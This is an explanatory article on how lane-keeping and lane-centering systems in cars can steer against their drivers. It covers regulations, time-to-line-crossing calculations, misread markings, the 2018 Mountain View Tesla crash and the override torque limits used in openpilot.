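# Mode Confusion and Automation Surprise in Driver-Assist Systems: Why a Car Can Steer Against Its Driver

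## How a car and its driver share the steering

Steering assistance is equipment that steers a car, or corrects its steering, while a person remains the driver. The simplest systems act for a second or two when the car drifts out of its lane. The most capable steer continuously for as long as the road and the driver allow. These systems usually find the lane with a camera, and the steering wheel moves when they steer.

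Suppose a driver enters roadworks where temporary yellow lines shift her lane two metres to the left, but the old white lines are still on the asphalt. As she follows the yellow lines, the steering wheel begins to turn right, back toward the white ones. She holds it against the pull until the two sets of lines meet and the pull stops. This is a steering conflict, because for a few seconds the driver and the system apply turning force in opposite directions. Quite possibly nothing in the car has failed. *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)*, a page in Honda's owner's manual, lists temporary markings and old lines left after road repairs among the conditions that can defeat lane detection. Kia's *Limitations of Lane Keeping Assist* includes construction areas among the places where the system "may operate unexpectedly".

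### Five kinds of assistance

What the driver in the roadworks feels depends on which system her car has. The five relevant kinds differ in when they act, for how long, and how much of the steering they leave to her.

| System | When it acts | For how long | What the driver still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | The car drifts across a detected line | A moment | All of the steering |
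| Lane keeping assist | The car nears or crosses a detected lane boundary | A brief push | All of the steering apart from the push |
| Emergency lane keeping | The car leaves its lane and nothing suggests that the driver meant it to | A warning, with a brief push at solid lines | All of the steering apart from the push |
| Lane centering | Whenever it is on and detects the lane | Continuously | Supervises, normally with hands on the wheel |
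| Hands-free driving | Whenever it is on and within its limits | Continuously | Watches the road, ready to steer at once |

Product names do not reliably show which of these rows a system belongs in. Honda's "Lane Keeping Assist System" is lane centering with a departure warning added, because it helps to hold the car in the middle of the lane. Official terms are not much clearer. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018) reproduces a 2017 edition of UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering equipment. That edition separates a "corrective steering function", which acts for a limited duration, from an "automatically commanded steering function", which can keep assisting. It places "lane departure avoidance" under the first and "lane keeping" under the second. It also places lane departure warning under the first, although a warning need not involve any steering.

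Emergency lane keeping is the version that European law requires. Under the timetable in Agence Europe's *Vehicle safety, European Commission launches consultation on emergency lane keeping systems* (2021), the requirement applies to new models of cars and vans from July 2022 and to existing models from July 2024. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) contains the technical rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Emergency Lane Keeping Systems (ELKS)* (2025) lists a proposal to carry them over into a UN regulation, No 178, as "adopted".

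The Commission requires a warning and a correction. The warning must work at least between 65 and 130 km/h, and it must come before the tyre is more than 30 cm past the inner edge of the line. The correction must work at least between 70 and 130 km/h and keep the car within the same 30 cm limit. This requirement applies when the car drifts sideways at no more than half a metre per second on a straight, flat, dry road with solid markings in good condition, which is very different from driving through roadworks.

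The Commission requires a corrective push at solid lines but only a warning at dashed ones, which drivers are allowed to cross. According to the Commission, current technology has great difficulty telling a deliberate crossing from a drift, and needless interventions would prompt drivers to switch the system off and lose its safety benefit.

It also counts the push itself as a haptic warning, meaning one that the driver feels. The force in the wheel therefore moves the car and is also supposed to tell the driver that the car was leaving its lane. A dashboard light must come on for at least a second with every push. A sound must follow if the push lasts longer than ten seconds, or if the system intervenes again within three minutes and the driver has not steered during the intervention. A driver who gets one short push in the roadworks has to work out what happened from the light and the push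 alone.

Unlike the features above, lane centering steers even when the driver has made no mistake. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Research & Evaluation* list describes it as "continuous lateral control", meaning side-to-side control. In Honda's version, the steering force grows as the car approaches a lane line. Honda's system needs detectable markings on both sides of the lane, works between about 45 and 90 mph, and stops working if the driver lets go of the wheel.

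Honda's lane centering also has the opposite default from the European emergency lane keeping system. It turns off whenever the driver stops the engine and stays off at the next start until she turns it on again. Emergency lane keeping comes back on at every start, and if a car lets the driver turn it off completely, doing so must take at least two deliberate actions. A driver who never touches a button may therefore have emergency lane keeping but not lane centering.

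Hands-free driving combines lane centering with automatic speed control and lets the driver take her hands off the wheel, though she must still watch the road. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rule for systems that control both steering and speed, requires the car to check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both. A later set of amendments added the technical requirements for hands-free features, according to a proposal by Germany, the Netherlands and the UK that GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

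### The SAE levels

Engineers and regulators classify these systems on a 0-to-5 scale from the standards body SAE International. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines the levels by the roles of the person and the system. Readers need only levels 0 to 3 to follow the disputes over steering.

At Level 0, "no driving automation", the car offers at most warnings and momentary help. PAVE's handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which reproduces SAE's chart, gives lane departure warning as an example. Lane keeping assist also belongs at Level 0. SAE International excludes it from the automation taxonomy because it only intervenes briefly in a potentially hazardous situation and does not change the driver's role. The same reasoning applies to emergency lane keeping, which works in the same way.

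Level 1 is sustained help with either steering, such as lane centering, or speed, such as adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car in front. Level 2, partial automation, is sustained help with both at once. Hands-free driving is still Level 2 if the person has to supervise. According to SAE's chart, as printed in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), "you are driving" even with your feet off the pedals and without steering.

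In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) explain that a Level 3 system handles all of the driving within set conditions, and the driver may turn to something else. When the conditions no longer hold, the system issues a takeover request, and the driver must be ready to resume control. PAVE gives a "traffic jam chauffeur" as an example of a Level 3 system.

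A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the whole car, so one car can pass through several levels on a single trip. If the speed control of a Level 2 system stops while the steering continues, UNECE treats the system as temporarily at Level 1, though the wheel may feel the same. A higher level does not mean stronger steering force, because the levels are based on how the driving is divided between the driver and the system. Even a car at Level 0, which has no automation in SAE's sense, can turn the wheel against its driver.

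### From the camera to the driver's hands

A camera behind the windscreen, near the rear-view mirror, films the road ahead. Software in a control unit detects the lane markings, estimates the car's position between them and calculates the turning force needed to bring it back to where it should be. The unit requests that force from the electric power steering, whose own control module commands a motor. The motor turns the steering gear, which turns the front wheels.

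Lane assistance can steer a car with the motor already installed for electric power steering. Carmakers adopted electric power steering largely for other reasons, such as fuel economy. Vehicle Service Pros' *Electronic Power Steering* credits it with an improvement of up to 2 percent, because it eliminates a hydraulic pump that can draw 10 horsepower. Becker, writing on research for NHTSA, cited estimates that over 70 percent of North American vehicles could have it by 2021. Once a car has a software-controlled steering motor, lane assistance needs little more than a camera and a program. Cars with the older hydraulic steering are harder to convert, and the European Commission gave them two extra years before emergency lane keeping became compulsory. Lane assistance can also correct a car's path by braking individual wheels, without the steering motor.

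NHTSA lists electric power steering as a "foundational" system for lane centering, meaning that the lane software builds on it. *Compliance of ISO 26262 Safety standard for Electric Power Assisted Steering System* includes a safety requirement that the motor provide the torque its control module commands under all operating conditions. A motor that meets this requirement perfectly will carry out a mistaken command just as it would a correct one, because it has no information about the road.

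Torque is turning force. On a steering wheel, it equals the force on the rim multiplied by the distance from the rim to the centre. It takes about 10 newtons to hold up a litre of water, and a 10-newton pull on a rim 0.19 metres from the centre produces a torque of 10 × 0.19 = 1.9 newton-metres (N·m).

In an ordinary car, a mechanical link connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, and the motor acts on that link. Becker describes the driver's and the motor's inputs as combining and then travelling together through the mechanism. Part of the link is a thin bar that twists slightly under load, and a sensor measures the twist as an indication of the driver's effort. If the motor turns the gear while the driver's hands stay still, the bar twists and the driver feels it pull on the steering wheel.

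A little arithmetic shows how the same motor can feel like help at one moment and resistance at the next. Leave friction aside and take a steering wheel at rest in a gentle bend. Then, with everything measured at the steering column,

driver's torque + motor's torque = torque with which the tyres resist.

Suppose the tyres resist with 6 N·m (all numbers here are invented for illustration). In normal driving the motor supplies 4 N·m and the driver 2, so the steering feels light. The lane software then places the lane further toward the outside of the bend and takes 3 N·m off the motor's share. The driver must now supply 5 N·m to hold the same course, and if she keeps to 2, the car runs wide. If the software takes off 5 N·m instead, the motor pushes against her with 1 N·m and she must supply 7 to hold her course. The effort she needs to prevail over the system is called the override force,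 and the law and the carmakers limit how much a system can require.

None of this necessarily applies to steer-by-wire systems, which UN Regulation 79 allows. They have no mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so the motor at the front wheels cannot push back at the driver. She feels only what the designers choose to reproduce at the steering wheel.

### The driver as supervisor

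Up to and including Level 2, the rules treat the person behind the wheel as the driver, regardless of what the steering motor is doing. UN Regulation 79 requires that the driver remain in "primary control" at all times and be able to override the assistance by deliberate action. For systems that combine steering and speed control, UNECE likewise requires the driver to monitor the road and the system constantly, and responsibility does not pass to the car. If the driver ignores the car's warnings and takes no action, the car must bring itself to a stop. SAE International adds that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. These texts govern vehicle approval and define terms, and UNECE expressly sets no requirements for drivers, whose duties come from traffic law. The rules still rely on the driver's attention, but UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems, which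 can check the driver's hands and eyes, cannot yet directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road.

### Three questions

The system in the roadworks pushed the wrong way, which can happen even when every part works as its makers intended. The system may steer toward an old lane line or away from a harmless curb. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe the engineering field that deals with such hazards, "safety of the intended functionality", as separate from the one that deals with parts that break.

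The push may have surprised the driver because she thought the system was off, a mistake the controls make easy. UNECE's definitions count a system as "on" both when it is active and when it is in stand-by and produces no steering. Honda's lane centering suspends itself when it can't detect the lane lines or when the driver turns the wheel quickly, and it resumes automatically once conditions are right again. The only signs are that some lines on the dashboard change colour or disappear, and a beep that the driver can disable. Researchers use the term mode confusion when a person's understanding of the system differs from its real state or rules. But a driver who knows exactly what is on can also be startled by where it steers.

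The last question is how control should pass between car and driver. In the roadworks, the driver took over by gripping harder, with no clear sign of whether the system had yielded or would push again. At Level 3, the car can start the transfer by issuing a takeover request to a driver who has stopped watching the road, as Level 3 allows.

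## How a misread line or curb becomes a push against the driver

Steering software works from a description of the road that it rebuilds from the camera image many times a second. The driver in the roadworks was holding the wheel against an error in that description. Errors can enter at several points between the lens and the steering motor, so a camera that detects painted lines better will prevent only some unwanted pushes.

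### From image to lane

The software has to find the lane lines in an image that also contains shadows, tyre marks and other cars. Recent lane detectors are mostly neural networks, programs that learn the task from example images. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) groups them into four approaches. Segmentation classifies every pixel as lane line or background, and a further step draws curves through the marked pixels. Row-wise classification picks one pixel for each line in each row of the image. Curve fitting produces the coefficients of a smooth curve directly, which takes so little computing that openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, can run on a device like a smartphone. Anchor-based detection starts from straight candidate lines and calculates how far to shift their points sideways.

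All of these methods except segmentation build in some assumption that lane lines run along the road and are smooth or nearly straight. This should help a network bridge a gap in worn paint, but it probably also makes the network more likely to mistake a tar seam or wheel rut for a line, since both run along the road and can be just as smooth.

After detecting lane lines, the software must choose which two bound the car's own lane and estimate how far away each one is and at what angle the car is approaching it. The resulting lane model can be wrong even when every detected line is real. Sato and Chen describe a network that misses the left line of the car's own lane but finds the left line of the next lane over. The steering software may then use the farther line as the boundary, place the middle of the lane too far left, and steer toward it.

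From this point, lane centering and lane keeping assist work differently. Lane centering turns the midpoints between the two lines into a path and continuously calculates the steering needed to follow it, so an error in the lane model directly affects the steering. Lane keeping assist does not steer until it predicts that the car will cross a boundary, so it needs an estimate of when that will happen.

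### Time to line crossing

The usual estimate is the time to line crossing, which Mammar, Glaser and Netto (2006), in *Time to Line Crossing for Lane Departure Avoidance*, define as the time the driver has left before the car crosses any lane boundary. On a straight road, with the car travelling in a straight line,

t = d / (v sin ψ)

where d is the distance from the front tyre to the line, v is the car's speed and ψ is the angle between its heading and the line. The product v sin ψ is the speed at which the car moves sideways.

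Suppose the driver in the roadworks is doing 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second. She is following the yellow line to the left, at an angle of 1 degree to the obsolete white line, and her front tyre is 0.4 metres from the white line. Her sideways speed is 22.2 × sin 1° = 0.39 metres per second, so she will cross the white line in t = 0.4 / 0.39, or about 1.0 seconds, as the temporary markings require.

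Whether that is soon enough to set off a correction depends on the car. In *Testing and Analysis of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keeping Assist System*, Nguyen, Famiglietti and colleagues (2021) let a Toyota Corolla, a Honda Civic, a Ford Explorer and a Chevrolet Tahoe, all from the 2019 and 2020 model years, drift out of their lanes at 45 and 65 mph on a straight, flat road with clear markings. On average, the cars began to correct 0.34 metres from the line and 0.66 seconds before crossing it. If our driver holds her course, she will be 0.34 metres from the line in about 0.15 seconds and 0.66 seconds from crossing it in about 0.4 seconds. A car that began correcting at either point would start steering her back before she had moved another 15 centimetres sideways.

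Nothing in the calculation shows that she is in the right. Her forward and sideways speeds are both in the range where the European rules require a correction at a solid line, and a driver who had fallen asleep and drifted at the same angle would produce the same numbers. To help the sleeping driver and leave her alone, a system needs information that is not in the formula.

The formula also assumes that the driver will do nothing new. A definition in a volume from the National Academies Press spells this out: the estimate holds if neither the speed nor the steering angle changes. Mammar and colleagues give a version for a car whose sideways speed is changing at a steady rate a:

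t = (−v sin ψ + √(v² sin² ψ + 2ad)) / a

If the driver of the same car at the same spot is already steering back, with a sideways acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared (about a fiftieth of the acceleration of gravity), then a is −0.2. The quantity under the root, 0.15 − 0.16, is negative, so there is no solution, and the car stops drifting about 2 centimetres short of the line. The simple formula still gives 1.0 seconds, so a system that relied on it could push against a driver who was already correcting the drift.

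Bends cause the opposite problem. If a car enters a bend pointing exactly along the lane, its angle is zero and the simple formula gives an infinite time, even though the car will run wide unless someone steers. The time is then roughly √(2d/a), where a is now v²/R and R is the radius of the bend. At 80 km/h on a 500-metre radius, a car 0.8 metres from the outer line has about 1.3 seconds. Mammar and colleagues concluded from their test-track data that the estimate must account for the car's own dynamics before it can indicate lane departure.

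Small measurement errors matter too. If the camera software measures the driver's angle as 1.5 degrees instead of 1, the estimated time falls from 1.0 to 0.69 seconds, nearly down to the average at which Nguyen's cars intervened.

### From threshold to torque

Lane keeping assist compares the estimated time until the car crosses the line, or its distance from the line, with a threshold and requests steering torque once that value crosses the threshold. The threshold need not be fixed. The patent text *Method and System for Detecting a Lane Departure Event* describes one that varies linearly with the car's sideways acceleration, up to a limit.

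Setting the system to intervene earlier gives the car more room to correct a real drift before it reaches a ditch or oncoming traffic, but it also pushes against more drivers who meant to be near the line. The number of deaths from lane departures is a good reason to accept some unwanted pushes. *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems* reports an analysis in which unintentional lane departures caused 11 percent of Australian casualty crashes but 55 percent of road deaths. The same analysis estimated that equipping cars with lane keeping assist and emergency lane keeping could reduce fatal crashes of this type by 22 percent.

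Manufacturers also turn off the push under certain conditions. Kia's lane keeping assist does not operate while the turn signal or the hazard lights are on, during a sharp lane change or sudden braking, or below 55 km/h. Some of these conditions are rough signs of what the driver intends. None of them turns off the push for a driver who follows a yellow line smoothly at 80 km/h without signalling.

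Unless a condition cancels it, the torque request goes to the electric power steering. The resulting movement is normally gentle. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the average correction involved 4.81 degrees of steering and a peak sideways acceleration of 0.09 g. The outer tyres still crossed the line by an average of 4 centimetres.

### False boundaries

An unwanted push can have four kinds of causes. The software may detect a boundary that does not exist or misinterpret a real one. Even when it identifies the boundary correctly, the driver may have a good reason to cross it, or the software may steer badly.

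Old paint is the most common example of a boundary that does not exist. In Auto.cz's *Jak funguje nenáviděný Lane Assist?* ("How does the hated Lane Assist work?"), the Czech road-safety expert Roman Budský describes motorways where crews painted new markings without fully removing the old ones, some of which remain very prominent. He points out that they can also mislead human drivers in the dark and wet. He also recalls an older system that mistook tractor ruts for lane markings and tried to steer the car toward a farm's closed gates.

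Seams and shadows can also be misread as lane lines. A strip of tar between two lanes of asphalt is long, straight and different in brightness from its surroundings, and so is the shadow edge of a crash barrier in low sun. A system cannot identify such a strip by brightness alone, because wet tar can reflect more light than the worn white line beside it.

Better detection should help here, because the error comes from misreading the road surface. A colour camera provides more information than one that records only brightness, and a neural network can learn to recognise tar from enough examples. Old lane paint is harder to exclude, because it is real lane paint and only its position relative to the newer lines shows that it no longer applies.

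### Real boundaries with the wrong meaning

In roadworks, temporary yellow lines take precedence over the permanent white ones, which may still be in perfect condition. In earlier years, journalists at Auto.cz had several times found that the steering wheel "fought" with them on restricted stretches of motorway, whatever the make of car, and pulled toward the white lines instead of the yellow ones. A developer at a carmaker's event told them informally that the camera was black-and-white, could not recognise the yellow line and followed the brightest white one.

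This sort of software error comes at a bad moment. According to Auto.cz, a driver least wants someone to jerk the wheel when crossing to the opposite carriageway beside a truck, on a wet road in below-freezing temperatures.

Tomáš Nouza, who heads an innovation team at the parts supplier Valeo, told Auto.cz that yellow lines are no longer a problem because cameras now recognise temporary lines and give them priority. The cameras also ignore the blue or green lines that mark parking zones. This is a supplier's description of what the technology can do, and Auto.cz warns that the newest cameras cost more and do not appear in every new car at once, so a new car may still miss the yellow lines. Giving yellow lines priority is also specific to Europe, since line colours mean different things in the United States.

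Curbs can cause the same problem as painted lines. Euro NCAP (2023), the European car-safety rating programme, counts the edge of the road among the boundaries that trigger emergency lane keeping. Reacting to road edges can help on unmarked country roads, where running off the road is a danger. At a junction, however, the curb often curves away into the side road. If the software treats that curve as the edge of the driver's lane, a driver who goes straight on appears to be leaving the lane, and the system may apply steering toward the side road.

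In these cases, the software lacks a rule for which boundary applies to the driver at that moment. Traffic signs often supply that rule, and Auto.cz notes that they outrank road markings. Yet lane assistance follows the markings, even in cars that can read some signs.

### A boundary the driver has reason to cross

A driver on a country road comes up behind a cyclist. The opposite lane is clear, so she starts to move left over the centre line to leave plenty of room. The car's software correctly locates the line and predicts that she will cross it, but it has no measurement of her reason for doing so.

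If she moves over 1 metre in 3 seconds, her sideways speed is 0.33 metres per second, a little less than in the roadworks. The wider and smoother her manoeuvre, the more it resembles the drift of a tired driver. A late swerve around the cyclist might count as a sharp lane change and cancel Kia's system, but a wide, smooth pass does not. Signalling would also cancel it, but many drivers would not think to signal when passing a cyclist.

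The European rules do not require a push at dashed lines, but a driver may also have a good reason to cross a solid line, such as passing a cyclist. Better lane detection would not help in that case. Detecting the cyclist would show why the driver is crossing, but other drivers may be avoiding a pothole, broken glass or a child who looks ready to run. In these cases, it matters most that the push is weak enough for the driver to overcome and that the system gives way quickly.

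### A badly executed correction

A car can also correctly detect the lane and the driver's drift and still make a bad correction. The Australasian New Car Assessment Program (ANCAP), which rates new cars for safety, set up a pilot study of this. According to RACQ's *ANCAP project assesses lane-keeping technology* (2024), the study was to measure steering force, the timing of interventions and the severity of corrections in cars that already had star ratings. Standard tests had mainly checked whether a car could prevent a lane departure.

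The Australian motoring site Carsales published some early results without the makers' names. In the emergency lane keeping test, a car that ANCAP used as a good example turned its steering wheel by 2.02 degrees at 1.26 degrees per second. One of the poor performers turned it by 13.57 degrees at 70.7 degrees per second. At constant rates, the first correction would have taken about 1.6 seconds and the second less than 0.2. Another car turned its wheel by 11.03 degrees at 89.21 degrees per second.

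In a road-edge test, the good car returned gradually to the middle of the lane, whereas the worst reacted early and severely. The test covered only a handful of cars, so it cannot show how common such tuning is, but it does show that two cars can respond very differently to the same boundary. A driver could reasonably call the early, severe reaction a fault.

A correction can also stop too soon. Auto.cz tested a Volkswagen Passat, which Valeo had fitted with recording equipment, on an airfield with lanes marked by dashed white lines. With no hands on the wheel, the car followed a long 90-degree bend at 50 km/h. At 60 km/h it steered halfway round, then stopped steering and ran across the neighbouring lane and off the painted road. Nouza explained that the sideways acceleration must not exceed 0.3 g and that each carmaker can choose its own limit within the standard. Sideways acceleration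 rises with the square of speed, so the same bend required 44 percent more at 60 km/h than at 50 km/h.

### What the owner's manuals concede

Manufacturers publish lists of the conditions that make their systems fail. Kia's list is almost word for word the same as Hyundai's *Lane Keeping Assist malfunction and limitations* for the 2025 Tucson, and most of the entries fit the causes above.

Rain, snow, dirt, worn paint and shadows across the lane make a boundary hard to detect. The system will then probably give no help, unless the software follows some other line, such as a zigzag line, a pedestrian crossing or a nearby marking that looks like a lane marking. The software may also detect something real and misinterpret it where lanes split, merge or suddenly disappear at a junction, and around tollgates, sidewalks, curbs and construction areas. Both companies still list construction areas,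 so neither is promising customers that the yellow-line problem is solved.

Companies admit limitations in these lists, but they have legal reasons to include anything that might go wrong, and they do not say how often each problem occurs. A driver who reads that curbs are a limitation cannot tell whether to expect trouble once a week or once in the life of the car. Some of the conditions, such as shade, rain, or a vehicle close in front, are so common that a driver who avoided them would hardly use the system.

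Hyundai adds that the system may not work properly even when no warning message appears. When the camera is blocked, the car can recognise that the image is useless and show a message on the dashboard. But an old white line in bright sun produces a clear image and a high-confidence detection, so the car has no sign that anything is wrong.

### Do better detection scores mean better steering?

Researchers usually compare lane detectors by how well they match lines that people drew on test images. The standard scoring dates from a 2017 competition by the company TuSimple. A detected point counts as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the human-drawn line, and a line counts as found if more than 85 percent of its points are correct. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of detected lines that are real with the share of real lines that the network detected.

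Sato and Chen doubted that these scores predict steering. A 20-pixel error may be harmless if the detected line runs parallel to the real one, and an error close to the car matters more than one far ahead. They ran four networks, one for each approach, on 100 one-second clips of real driving at more than 30 mph. In a simulation, openpilot's steering controller followed the lane each network detected, and they recorded the car's largest distance from the middle of the lane. They repeated the test with a patch on the road, 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long, that carried a pattern designed to mislead the network.

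| Network | F1 score, normal road | Deviation, normal road | F1 score, with patch | Deviation, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (segmentation) | 0.84 | 0.21 m | 0.31 | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast (row-wise) | 0.81 | 0.18 m | 0.21 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet (curve fitting) | 0.50 | 0.20 m | 0.13 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT (anchor-based) | 0.75 | 0.21 m | 0.14 | 0.72 m |

The standard F1 score would have been a poor guide for choosing among these four networks. On a normal road, the scores range from 0.50 to 0.84, yet the deviations differ by only 3 centimetres. With the patch, PolyLaneNet and LaneATT have practically the same score, but one car strays almost twice as far as the other. PolyLaneNet has the lowest score of all and the smallest deviation.

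Sato and Chen also argue that recent gains in the score may have made driving worse, because score and deviation correlate negatively on normal roads, at −0.55 or below. That conclusion does not follow from their definitions. Deviation is a distance, and less of it is better, so a negative correlation means that higher scores went with smaller deviations. The table is better evidence than the correlation, but it covers one second of simulated steering with networks from before 2023, and an engineered patch is much more unusual than an old white line.

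Newer work has moved to production cars. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) found that the systems strayed significantly more than human drivers on curved roads, particularly in sharp bends. In its failure statistics, the main contributors were faded markings, low contrast, sharp curvature and certain combinations of these. These conditions explain why a system loses the lane better than they explain why it pushes the wrong way, because a wrong push requires the software to detect a line and act on it.

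There is much less documentation of how often production cars push against a driver who is steering correctly. Counting these cases would require a record of every intervention and a judgement of whether the driver was right each time. There is also some disagreement about who is responsible for preventing them. Van Ratingen of Euro NCAP told Carsales that carmakers were blaming his organisation for intrusive systems they had fitted for points and marketing. He thought manufacturers were responsible for making sure the systems "are not annoying and don't have false positives", though Euro NCAP would add real-world testing. ANCAP told Carsales that its own pilot would inform its test protocols for 2026 to 2028.

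### Mountain View: a misreading that met no resistance

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing its driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the final seconds from data stored in the car.

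The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The NTSB describes its steering function, Autosteer, as lane-keeping assist, but Autosteer steers continuously, so this report classes it as lane centering. An exit lane split off to the left ahead of the car. The gore, a long triangle of empty pavement bounded by two white lines, lay between the exit lane and the driver's lane and widened to about 5 metres at the barrier. It could look much like a lane to a camera.

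About 5.9 seconds and 170 metres before the barrier, Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, toward the gore. This small movement was well within the range of the corrections in ANCAP's pilot. Autosteer detected no torque from the driver then or at any time before the impact. Two seconds after the steering movement, the car was in the middle of the gore with no vehicle ahead of it, and the cruise control began to accelerate from 62 mph toward the driver's set speed of 75 mph. The car hit the barrier's damaged crash cushion at 71 mph. The driver had neither braked nor steered, and a game was open on his phone.

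NTSB could not establish exactly why Autosteer turned left. The gore's right-hand line, which should have kept the car in its lane, was worn and faded where the car crossed it, and the left-hand line was more visible. Tesla's engineers suspected that the system had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, or had identified a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The sun was also shining toward the camera, but NTSB could not determine what effect this had. It did find that the vision software's limitations had led the car out of its lane.

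The car gave no warning that it was travelling through the gore. That would be expected if the software had classified the gore as a lane, since a car in the middle of its lane needs no warning. Tesla later added an immediate alert for when the software detects unusual lane lines and the driver's hands are off the wheel. The NTSB did not know whether this alert would have prevented the crash.

The same driver had probably encountered the same misreading before. On 27 February and 19 March, during his morning commute, Autosteer had steered left at what appears to have been the same gore. Both times the car detected his hands on the wheel, and he ended the conflict within 2 seconds by steering back to the right, which overrode the system. After the second occasion he wrote to a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Four days later the system steered toward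 the gore again, but there was no conflict because he was not steering against it.

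## What it takes to override the system

On the two mornings when the driver at Mountain View steered his car back from the gore, he ended each conflict within 2 seconds. In other cases, a car may resist the driver through a whole bend and then stop resisting so suddenly that it lurches the other way. Both count as overrides because the driver's input prevails, but the second is much harder on the driver. How hard an override is depends on the force the driver needs, how long the driver has to keep it up, and the jolt when the opposing torque ends.

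Drivers can overpower lane-assist software on the road because engineers cap the torque it may request, usually taking the car's speed into account. Without that cap, a driver would not be strong enough. A power-steering motor of around one horsepower can put more torque on the steering wheel than a person can, and cars that park themselves use much of that torque at walking pace.

### Force, time and the jolt

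UN Regulation 79 is usually quoted as limiting the force needed to override the system to 50 N at the rim. On a steering wheel with a 0.19-metre radius, that is 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 N·m, about the torque exerted by five litres of water hung from the side of the wheel. On a smaller wheel with a 0.17-metre radius, the same force gives 8.5 N·m.

This limit is generous. In the bend worked out earlier, the driver needed 7 N·m, which is 37 N at the rim and well within the limit.

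The UN working group's draft rules for automated steering required designers to suppress "excessive intervention of steering control" so that the driver could still steer. Two engineers could easily disagree about what is excessive. OICA's *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016), from the carmakers' international association, asked instead for objective thresholds, which would at least give testers a number to measure against.

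But a limit on force does not limit how long the driver has to push. A correction from lane keeping assist is over in a second or two, while lane centering can steer against the driver for as long as the road keeps bending. A quarter-circle bend with a radius of 500 metres is 785 metres long and takes 35 seconds at 80 km/h. Most adults could probably apply 50 N with both hands for a moment, but holding it for 35 seconds is harder.

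When a system suddenly stops resisting, the driver's own effort causes the jolt. In the same bend, the tyres resist with 6 N·m, the driver supplies 7 N·m and the motor opposes her with 1 N·m. If the system suddenly cancels, the motor returns to its usual 4 N·m of assistance while she is still supplying 7 N·m. Together they apply 11 N·m against the tyres' 6 N·m, and the surplus of 5 N·m turns the car further into the bend until she relaxes. The surplus equals the torque the lane software had been taking away, so a system that resists harder causes a worse lurch when it stops. Ordinary power steering also helps more when the driver turns harder, which could make the real surplus larger.

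If the system fades out over half a second, she has time to ease off. The price is another half-second of conflict.

### Cancelling above a threshold

The simplest way to resolve a conflict between the driver and the steering assistance is to switch the assistance off once the driver's torque passes a set value. Tesla's Autosteer works this way. *APP_w025_LC_Steering_Override*, an entry in Tessie's third-party list of Tesla's internal alerts, describes the event as the driver applying enough torque to cancel Autosteer.

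With a threshold of 3 N·m, the system keeps its full steering torque when the driver applies 2.9 N·m to the wheel and drops all of it at once when the driver reaches 3 N·m. This suits a driver who wants the system off, but it makes the jolt as large as possible unless the designers make the torque fade out gradually.

The threshold is hard to set because the sensor in the steering column measures only twist. A pothole can twist the column briefly, so the torque must persist before the software cancels the assistance. The weight of a hand on the rim also twists it. If the threshold is too low, the assistance will drop out unintentionally, and a driver who does not notice may go on expecting the car to steer. Raising the threshold means the driver must apply more force to override the system.

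### Shrinking the system's torque

Another approach keeps the assistance on but lowers the torque it may use as the driver pushes against it. Take a straight road and some illustrative numbers. The system may apply up to 3 N·m, and it loses 2 N·m of that for each newton-metre of opposition beyond the first. If D is the driver's opposing torque, the limit above 1 N·m is

limit = 3 − 2(D − 1)

and the limit stays at zero once it gets there.

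| Driver's opposing torque | Force at the rim (0.19 m) | System's permitted torque |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 N·m | 5 N | 3.0 N·m |
| 1.5 N·m | 8 N | 2.0 N·m |
| 2.0 N·m | 11 N | 1.0 N·m |
| 2.5 N·m | 13 N | 0 |

The driver matches the system when D = 3 − 2(D − 1), which gives 1.67 N·m. Without the rule, she would need the full 3 N·m to hold her course. The rule cuts the torque she needs by 44 percent, and there is hardly any jolt because the opposing torque fades as she pushes. But she has to keep pushing for as long as the software commands a different course, because the system's torque returns if she relaxes.

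A patent text on USPTO.report describes a steering feature whose torque limit falls as the driver's torque rises. While the limit is reduced, the feature is "suppressed but remains enabled and active." The patent calls the relationship inversely proportional, but a strictly inverse proportion would never bring the limit to zero, whereas a linear decrease would.

Torque Interceptor 2's *Torque Limits*, the documentation for an add-on device that lets lane software steer, explains that such a limit prevents the feeling that the steering wheel is fighting the driver. The device also has a fixed maximum torque and a limit on how quickly the torque may change.

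### The limits in openpilot's code

The openpilot program replaces a car's own lane software and sends torque requests to the factory power steering. Its code is public, so anyone can read the torque figures it uses. According to a comment in the code, contributors should base the maximum for Hyundai and Kia models on the highest torque that the factory lane system requests, so the figures also give some indication of how much the carmaker allows.

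On these cars, openpilot applies the shrinking rule with the same slope as in the example, lowering the limit by 2 units for each unit of opposition beyond an allowance. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published values.

| Cars | Largest request | Allowance | Opposition that brings it to zero | Time to build up | Time to fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most older-network Hyundai and Kia models | 384 | 50 | 242 | 1.28 s | 0.55 s |
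| A listed group, including the Kia Forte and Hyundai Elantra | 255 | 50 | 178 | 0.85 s | 0.36 s |
| Models on a newer data network, such as the Hyundai Ioniq 5 | 270 | 250 | 385 | 1.35 s | 0.90 s |

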